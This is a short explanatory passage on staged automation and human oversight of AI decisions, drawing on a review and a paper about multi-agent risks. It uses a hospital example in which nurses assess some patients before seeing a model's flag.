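The review recommends automating responses in steps. Software should first recommend an action, later carry it out with a person's approval, and act alone only once its decisions have proved correct. Some actions can't wait for approval, such as blocking an answer that contains a customer's account number. In that case, people can set the rule beforehand and read a sample of the blocked answers afterwards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions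 and sending those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect to a person.

The same paper suggests reserving some decisions for people, so that they keep the skills they need to oversee the rest. In the hospital, nurses could assess a random 5% of patients before seeing the model's flag. About 25 of the 500 patients who deteriorate each month would be in this group. No patient would lose the benefit of the model, because the nurses would see the flag straight afterwards. The hospital would learn how well its nurses do without the model and get some judgements for its test set that the model had not influenced.
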